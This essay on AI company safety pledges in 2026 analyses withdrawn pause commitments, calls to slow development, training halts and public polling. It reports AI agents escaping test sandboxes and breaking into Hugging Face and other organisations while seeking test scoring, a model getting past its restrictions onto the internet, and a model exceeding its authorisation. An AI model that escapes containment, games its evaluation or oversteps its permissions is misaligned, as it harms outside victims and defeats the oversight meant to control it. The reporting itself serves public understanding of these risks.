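OpenAI's Sam Altman initially defended Anthropic, telling CNBC on 27 February that he "mostly" trusted the company and suggesting that OpenAI shared its red lines. Within hours of the Pentagon cutting ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion needs independent support. His criticism is also a little awkward because Anthropic's own restrictions for the Pentagon were contractual terms that it couldn't enforce technically. Which company secured stronger limits depends on the exact contract wording and on whether anyone can check compliance.

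The government's treatment of Anthropic became friendlier after 7 April, when the company announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave government partners access, and on 17 April Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". But the Pentagon kept its ban, and in June the Commerce Department restricted a later model, Fable 5.

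Lin thought a government that truly feared sabotage would not have sought Anthropic's help with such sensitive work. This is a good but not conclusive argument against the claim that the company was hostile. Mythos was for defensive cybersecurity, which Anthropic had never restricted, so an official could consistently welcome its help there and reject it for weapons. Michael drew roughly that distinction in November, when he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". These restrictions sound broader than the two exclusions, but they may come from older terms that Anthropic had offered to drop, since the new contract was never signed. Lin's March injunction had also freed agencies to use Claude, so Mythos may not have been the only reason for the change.

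The perception that Anthropic was extreme therefore does little to explain the original disagreement, which was about contract terms. It better explains the scale of the penalty, since officials attacked the company's ideology and extended the ban far beyond military software. But Anthropic's supposed radicalism mattered much less once the company had something they needed. If OpenAI really did hold the same red lines when it made its deal, those lines alone can't have made Anthropic unacceptable, and Anthropic's public defiance probably made the difference.

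## Withdrawn pledges to pause and later calls to slow down

A new version of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026 without the company's pledge to pause, its best-known safety promise. Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his deadline the same day, but nothing on record links the two events. Within a week, Anthropic had refused to give way to the Pentagon. By September, Amodei was urging the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI had halted some of its own training.

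### What Anthropic promised

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards against misuse and theft into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones as models became more dangerous. Anthropic made this a pledge to pause by writing, in a sentence quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

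Anthropic's promise to pause applied whatever other companies did, with one exception. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reversed this. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay.

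| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
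| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | None to delay |

(The last row is an inference from the other three. Anthropic doesn't list it.)

Anthropic's working definition of a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The first two rows would therefore not apply to a model that could help make a weapon but couldn't speed up research that much.

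The situation in the last row is probably the most likely. The leading companies are close together, and strong evidence about a rival's private safety work is hard to get. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It could still choose to delay, but the policy wouldn't oblige it to.

Some of Anthropic's promises remained unconditional. It said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and have outsiders review those reports in some circumstances. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. In April, Anthropic gave the trust that elects most of its directors the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The appendix on competitors was still in version 3.4 of the policy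 in July.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from developing one further if the risk remained "critical". The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the clause, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

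Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's safety index judged that later versions of the policy had in effect cancelled this commitment. Meta promised in its February 2025 framework to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk, and the index's review panel found that Meta had also backslid.

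The institute's report calls this a "moving goalpost", which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reworded as "moving the goalposts". The reviewers' main complaint was that, at every developer, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". One company that relaxes its practices can therefore give all the others grounds to relax theirs.

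Anthropic's own list of changes supports the charge. In May 2025 the company put its third level of safeguards into effect for the first time. The same month, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defended the change on technical grounds, saying that few employees could steal a model and that it mainly feared misuse by large numbers of users. That may well be right, but changing the standard in the same month the company had to meet it was likely to raise suspicion.

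### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND thinks nobody can currently meet its top standard for protecting model weights.

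Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely and then claimed to comply. It says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for changing the text openly.

The most disputed reason for withdrawing the pledge to pause is competition. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

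A made-up example shows what this argument needs. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival has a 10% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8%

If the careful company stops and the rival carries on, the total risk falls to 10%. So the pause makes the world safer unless it raises the rival's own risk above 11.8%. That could happen if customers and engineers moved to the rival and helped it go faster, or if the rival had been copying the careful company's safety research. A pause might also embarrass the rival into being more careful. Anthropic's argument is a forecast that could be correct, but the company doesn't estimate any of these effects and concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

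Critics object that a pause pledge that lapses under competition gives no assurance when people most need it, because a company is most tempted to carry on when a rival is close. On AI safety forums, some added that competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and that if Anthropic had meant it would pause only if others did, it could have written that.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety pledges worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. This is a good question because Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Any rivals that copied Anthropic's pledge may now withdraw theirs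 too.

### Were the founders ever cautious?

Some forum critics go further and argue that Anthropic's founders were never cautious. They point to the founders' years at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and size. The critics say the paper showed competitors how to go faster.

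Hao also records Amodei's defence that OpenAI should scale up quickly but delay releasing the result, to give itself time to make the most capable model safe before a less careful company caught up. This argument only makes sense if someone else would soon have built such a model anyway. Hao found that Google's leaders held back from large investments until ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that the founders did speed up AI development, though nobody can say by how much.

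The dispute arises partly because people treat worry and caution as the same thing. Amodei's early writing suggests that he was worried, but he responded by trying to reach the front of AI development, and in 2026 he gave much the same reason for not stopping alone. On this reading, the unconditional pledge of 2023 departed from what the company's founders had long believed, and version 3.0 of the policy returned to it.

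### Employees ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

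Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why employees would look to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A company in that position may sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to start one. If it could check that its rivals had stopped, it could agree to stop for as long as they did.

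In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years and said it noticeably increased his hope that humanity will survive. He counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The endorsements are evidence of the companies' positions, but they make later signatures weaker evidence of courage, since employees risk little by signing a letter their employer supports.

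The companies' calls for restraint had the same weakness as their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noted in its July report that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they might support a pause. But each wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

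Resigning is a far greater sacrifice than signing a call to slow down. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, who criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI when he resigned in September, left before his Anthropic shares had vested, so he seems to have given up money to speak out. That is good evidence that he believed his criticisms, but not that they were right, and a single resignation can't show what his colleagues thought. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon with making safety concerns mainstream and mentions a suspicion that the episode was part of an orchestrated campaign.

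### Amodei's essay and its readers

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. His second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

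His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to extend these standards and limits to authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The essay therefore did not restore the pledge Anthropic had withdrawn in February.

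Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one. He said models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so studying their safety would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two could now be used well. The argument is reasonable, but it partly conflicts with Anthropic's policy of September 2023, in which the company promised to pause in some circumstances.

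Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, but Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but didn't want a few companies to control the technology.

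Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and that he mentioned Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security.

Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy" and saying that slowing down would help China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, instead saw the essay as an attempt to hold China back. Grech complains that Altman and Musk then said nothing in defence of the idea, though Alberto records one reply from Altman, who suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

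Readers who called the essay self-serving pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares, and David Sacks again questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful criticism. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, a leading company has an interest in a slowdown that keeps every company in its current place.

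People who want AI development to stop thought the plan was far too weak. The text partly supports their complaint, because the step that limits progress depends on other companies, and the step that binds Anthropic does not directly limit anything.

### Costly signals

Economists have a way to think about sincerity when nobody can read minds. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who was only pretending. Suppose a company gains B from looking careful, and an act of caution costs it C. A sincere company also values the reduction in danger for its own sake, by an amount V. It will act if B + V is greater than C, while an insincere one will act only if B alone is greater than C. The act separates the two only if

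B < C < B + V

If B is $100 million and V is $300 million, both companies would publish a statement that costs $1 million, but only the sincere one would accept a delay that costs $250 million. Neither would accept a halt that costs $1 billion, so cost could be another reason a sincere company fails Sacks's test of slowing down alone.

A conditional pause is a weak signal because the company may never have to carry it out. If the $250 million delay has a 10% chance of happening, the expected cost is $25 million, low enough that the insincere company would promise it too. For this reason, outsiders can learn little from Anthropic's February appendix. They would learn more if the conditions were met and the company paused.

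Amodei's essay is fairly weak evidence of sincerity, because he wrote that coordinated pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would attract sincere and insincere companies alike. The evaluators are better evidence, because they could report something embarrassing shortly before or after a share sale, though how much better depends on what Anthropic lets them publish. Musk's three words required almost no sacrifice from him, and International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

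Altman announced on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, calling a sale "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. He may have given up very little, because his finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's pauses were real events with real costs, which makes them more informative than anything its leaders said.

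| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | Some work on its unreleased model Astra | Release to selected customers began on 3 September |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Resumed |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Started again |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed without internet access |
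| From October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The restart on 28 August and the release on 3 September come from OpenAI and AFP.)

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. The expert panel considered that framework weakened, but it still helped to stop some work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the slowdown one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

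OpenAI described significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also acted alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which it portrayed as speeding up. OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the view that no company can stop unless its competitors do too. But the two training halts lasted about 25 days in total, and Anthropic's argument in February was about pauses long enough to lose a lead.

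OpenAI's September halt began after a model in training got past its restrictions and reached the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, so NDTV probably dropped a digit.) During the halt, OpenAI had its agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

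These halts are weaker evidence of caution than their cost suggests, because OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had already broken into other companies' systems, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and tougher regulation. In the terms used above, B was unusually large, and even a company that cared nothing for safety might have stopped to make repairs. The halts show that OpenAI will stop after something goes wrong. Its suspension of early work on Astra is better evidence of how it responds to a warning alone, because it acted on test results, though it began releasing the model less than four weeks later.

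Anthropic says it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. It too had discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, so the same caution applies.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best signal of the group, because a delay with no fixed end is harder to fake than a promise. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named it as a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards, and gave no release date. The decision also made some commercial sense, since few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

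Withholding a model from sale is also easier to check than halting its training, since outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that training has stopped. Evaluators with the same access as employees could confirm a halt, which would make future halts more convincing and might make it easier for rivals to agree on one.

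## Public opinion after AI agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026 because its agents had broken into another company's systems the month before. In the polls that followed, large majorities of Americans wanted slower AI development and stricter safety rules. But majorities of about the same size had wanted this for years, and none of the polls clearly shows that the break-in changed many minds.

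### Who disclosed what

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped and entered Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) said they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, which studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

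Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. The company also told the police. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

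Accounts differ on when OpenAI first noticed a problem. The company wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face's post. Both could be true if staff saw odd behaviour without realising where it had led. Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before the two companies' teams spoke.

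OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check the records of its own tests. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environments. O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, add that an older model continued after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet, while the newest one stopped.

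### What pollsters asked in the autumn

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September, two months after the break-in. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans*, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Like other "doing enough" questions, this one partly measures how dangerous people think AI is. In the same poll, 73% said that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the reverse.

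Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and published the results on 30 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The result is more convincing because the question mentioned slower development instead of asking only about safety. But Quinnipiac didn't specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed them, and support might fall once people learned the details.

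The Quinnipiac poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing harm. Humans came first by 52% to 33%. The Hugging Face attack was of the second kind, so even after a summer of news about runaway agents, more people feared misuse. (That doesn't mean the attack failed to raise fears of agents, since the September result alone can't show a change.)

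About 8 in 10 adults in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 8 October 2026) reports nearly equal support for protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on both priorities but differed more on speed. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans.

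People can support both safety and speed when a poll doesn't make them choose. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The Reuters/Ipsos poll is more useful to legislators because respondents had to choose between safety and the AI race.

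Trust in the people running the companies was low in every poll that measured it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In November, 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group the survey asked about, according to Pew Research Center's *Key finding* (2026). "Tech leaders" includes many people who have nothing to do with advanced AI, so that figure is weak evidence of how the public judged the summer's incidents. Johnson (2026) treated the distrust as an election issue in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*. As early as July 2023, 82% of voters said they didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

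### Did the break-in change anyone's mind?

Americans also wanted slower AI development well before July 2026. The 2023 poll, commissioned by a think tank that favours caution, showed this, as did results reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | When | Choice offered | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
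| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | 18–21 July 2023 | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | Get AI right even if slower, or move fast despite errors | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | to 20 September 2026 | A slowdown would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% | 13% |
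| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated (30%) and slowing down (47%) | 77% | — |
| AP-NORC | published October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% | 8% |

(The dash marks a missing figure.)

The wording of the poll questions explains the differences in the second-to-last column much better than a drop in caution after the break-in does. Nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample was unsure or gave no answer. Among those who took a side, 81% favoured slowing down, about the same as in the Fox poll nine months earlier.

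Differences in wording can also create a false trend between polls by the same pollster. In August 2025, 47% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for humanity, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. In September 2026, 39% said that it was having a negative impact on society. The lower figure doesn't establish that opinion of AI improved, because the second question was about AI's current effect and half the respondents chose neither positive nor negative.

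The best comparison is between Quinnipiac's polls of March and September 2026, which both asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac calls little changed from March. If both polls had a margin of error of 3.5 points, a real change of less than about 5 points could have gone undetected. The polls did show a rise in the share who would oppose a data centre in their community, from 65% to 72%. Claims Journal links that opposition to rising electricity prices, which are unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in.

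The result that looks most like an effect of the summer's news is the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since the pollster first asked in March. Chance alone could produce such a rise. The standard error of a percentage measures how far it typically strays by luck of the draw. For a share p among n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.36 points for the 39%. If the August sample was also about 1,277 people, the figure for the 36% is 1.34 points. The standard error of the difference is then

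√(1.36² + 1.34²) ≈ 1.9 points

The 3-point rise is about 1.6 times its standard error, below the ratio of about 2 that researchers usually look for. If opinion hadn't moved, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of less than 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed to survey about 2,000 people in each month for a 3-point rise to be statistically significant. Rounding adds some doubt, because the unrounded rise could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points.

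Even a clear rise wouldn't have shown much about the break-in, because August is the wrong month to start from. OpenAI had admitted responsibility on 21 July, so any immediate effect should already be in the August figure. A reading from June would be a better baseline. Plenty else also happened between the two polls:

- On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published detailed reports on the break-in.
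- On 1 September OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking.
- By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own.
- Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of such an outcome within a decade above 10%.
- On 12 September Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace.
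- Candidates in the November elections were campaigning on data centres and jobs.

In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The companies' warnings are therefore at least as likely a cause as the break-in, though the two are hard to separate because Amodei cited the break-in as one of his reasons for calling for a slowdown.

Opinion of AI then improved. In September 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By 1–5 October the split was 46% to 45%, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the 10-point net change is 2.3 standard errors, so it probably isn't just noise. Republicans' net rating moved more than most, from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September and +15 in October.

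The recovery came days after President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Republicans may have followed his lead, although 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the event. If the September dip reflected the summer's incidents, their effect had mostly faded within a month. A slower rise in worry may matter more. Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had already risen 7 points in the two years to December 2025.

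### Does one company's failure hurt the others?

Michael Barnett and Andrew King tested this idea on the US chemical industry in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They found that an accident at one company also lowered the share prices of others. The effect shrank after the industry created Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, at the end of the 1980s.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, including the cost of new regulation, so the shares of a company's rivals can fall even if the public thinks no worse of them. Researchers can't repeat the study on OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most involved here, because neither had publicly traded shares in July.

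Some people might blame the whole AI industry for one company's mistake because they can't tell the companies apart. Navigator Research found in October that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83% with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Others may reason that companies with similar methods probably have similar weaknesses. Someone who trusted Anthropic less on 22 July because of what OpenAI's agents had done would have seen that suspicion confirmed eight days later.

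To measure how much the break-in hurt each company's reputation, a pollster would have to ask the same question about the company before and after July. Morning Consult's monthly brand ratings would allow this, but the figures Laughlin published end in April. Ratings of the companies' leaders exist from before and after the break-in, but they come from different pollsters.

| Leader | Net rating in May (Veleonis) | Net rating in October (Navigator Research) | Favourable share of those with an opinion, October |
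|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | −51 | −9 | 37% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | −33 | −6 | 33% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | −66 | −26 | 34% |

(The last column is arithmetic on the published shares.)

The Veleonis and Navigator polls can't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face raised or lowered Altman's popularity, even though his net rating was 42 points higher in Navigator's. The polls evidently treated people who didn't know him very differently. His net rating of −51 in the Veleonis poll means that at least 51% of that sample viewed him unfavourably, whereas only 35% of Navigator's sample had any opinion of him.

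Even a good monthly series would have only a short period in which to detect spillover from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic had its own incidents to explain from 30 July, and those could also explain a later fall in its ratings. A survey experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents about the OpenAI incident, then ask everyone to rate Anthropic and Google. If the informed half gave lower ratings, the difference would be spillover, though it would be smaller if some respondents already knew about the incident.

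### Was candour rewarded?

OpenAI and Anthropic were in different positions when they made their announcements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the incidents happened | 11–13 July | From April |
| What the victims knew | Hugging Face had caught the attack but not identified the culprit | Two of the three organisations knew nothing; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
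| When the company traced them to its models | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| Public statement | 21 July | 30 July |
| Named the victims | Yes | No |

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but it had little choice. Suppose that owning up costs a company D in reputation, that exposure by someone else would cost F, and that the chance of exposure is q. A company that cares only about its image will own up if

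D < qF

Hugging Face and the police were already investigating, so OpenAI was likely to be exposed, and even a cynical company would probably have confessed. Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for months. If the chance of exposure seemed to be 20%, a selfish company in Anthropic's position would have stayed silent unless exposure would hurt it more than five times as much as confession. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. Still, Anthropic had to warn the victims, any of whom could have gone public, and it spoke after OpenAI had received the first bad publicity.

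The two companies also presented the news differently. OpenAI titled its post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out whose models caused the incident, although OpenAI states this plainly in the text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) has a more direct title. OpenAI released further details in stages, disclosing on 28 July that its models had also used four accounts on other services during the attack and a few more accounts in other tests.

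People in the industry mainly asked OpenAI to disclose more. Fortune (2026) described significant pressure from security researchers and executives to publish a fuller account. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency", but he also said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he thanked the company for its collaboration in OpenAI's statement. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research for an outside review. METR's account of the agents' goals differs somewhat from OpenAI's first explanation, which suggests that the review was useful.

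Hugging Face also complained that the AI industry in general had been too strict with the victim of the attack and too lax in its own tests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a free model from Z.ai, one of the companies near the bottom of the expert safety index. OpenAI, however, had run its agents without some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Hugging Face said that this was not an argument against safeguards.

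The press gave Anthropic little visible credit for coming forward. Reuters led with the news that Claude had hacked three companies, and O'Neill and Ghaffary stressed that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed. Both articles included Anthropic's explanation. In O'Neill and Ghaffary's article, the only praise for Anthropic's transparency came from Irregular, which had helped cause the problem and has a business relationship to protect.

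Politicians didn't clearly distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic either. According to O'Neill and Ghaffary, some responded to the series of break-ins by calling for federal guardrails. A Senate inquiry later singled out OpenAI, but OpenAI's agents had carried out a much larger attack than Anthropic's, so the inquiry is weak evidence that anyone was rewarding Anthropic's openness.

There is also no sign of a reward from the public. Among Americans who had an opinion in October, Amodei did no better than Altman. They were four points apart, but too few people knew Amodei for that difference to be meaningful.

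OpenAI's disclosure most clearly benefited people outside the company. It led Anthropic to review 141,006 test sessions, and two organisations learned of intrusions they would otherwise have missed. Anthropic then urged other developers to do similar reviews. A company that discloses an incident bears the embarrassment, while its rivals and their victims get much of the benefit. Companies that consider only their own reputations therefore tend to disclose too little, which is a good argument for making such reports compulsory.

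## How lawmakers and regulators act on their judgement

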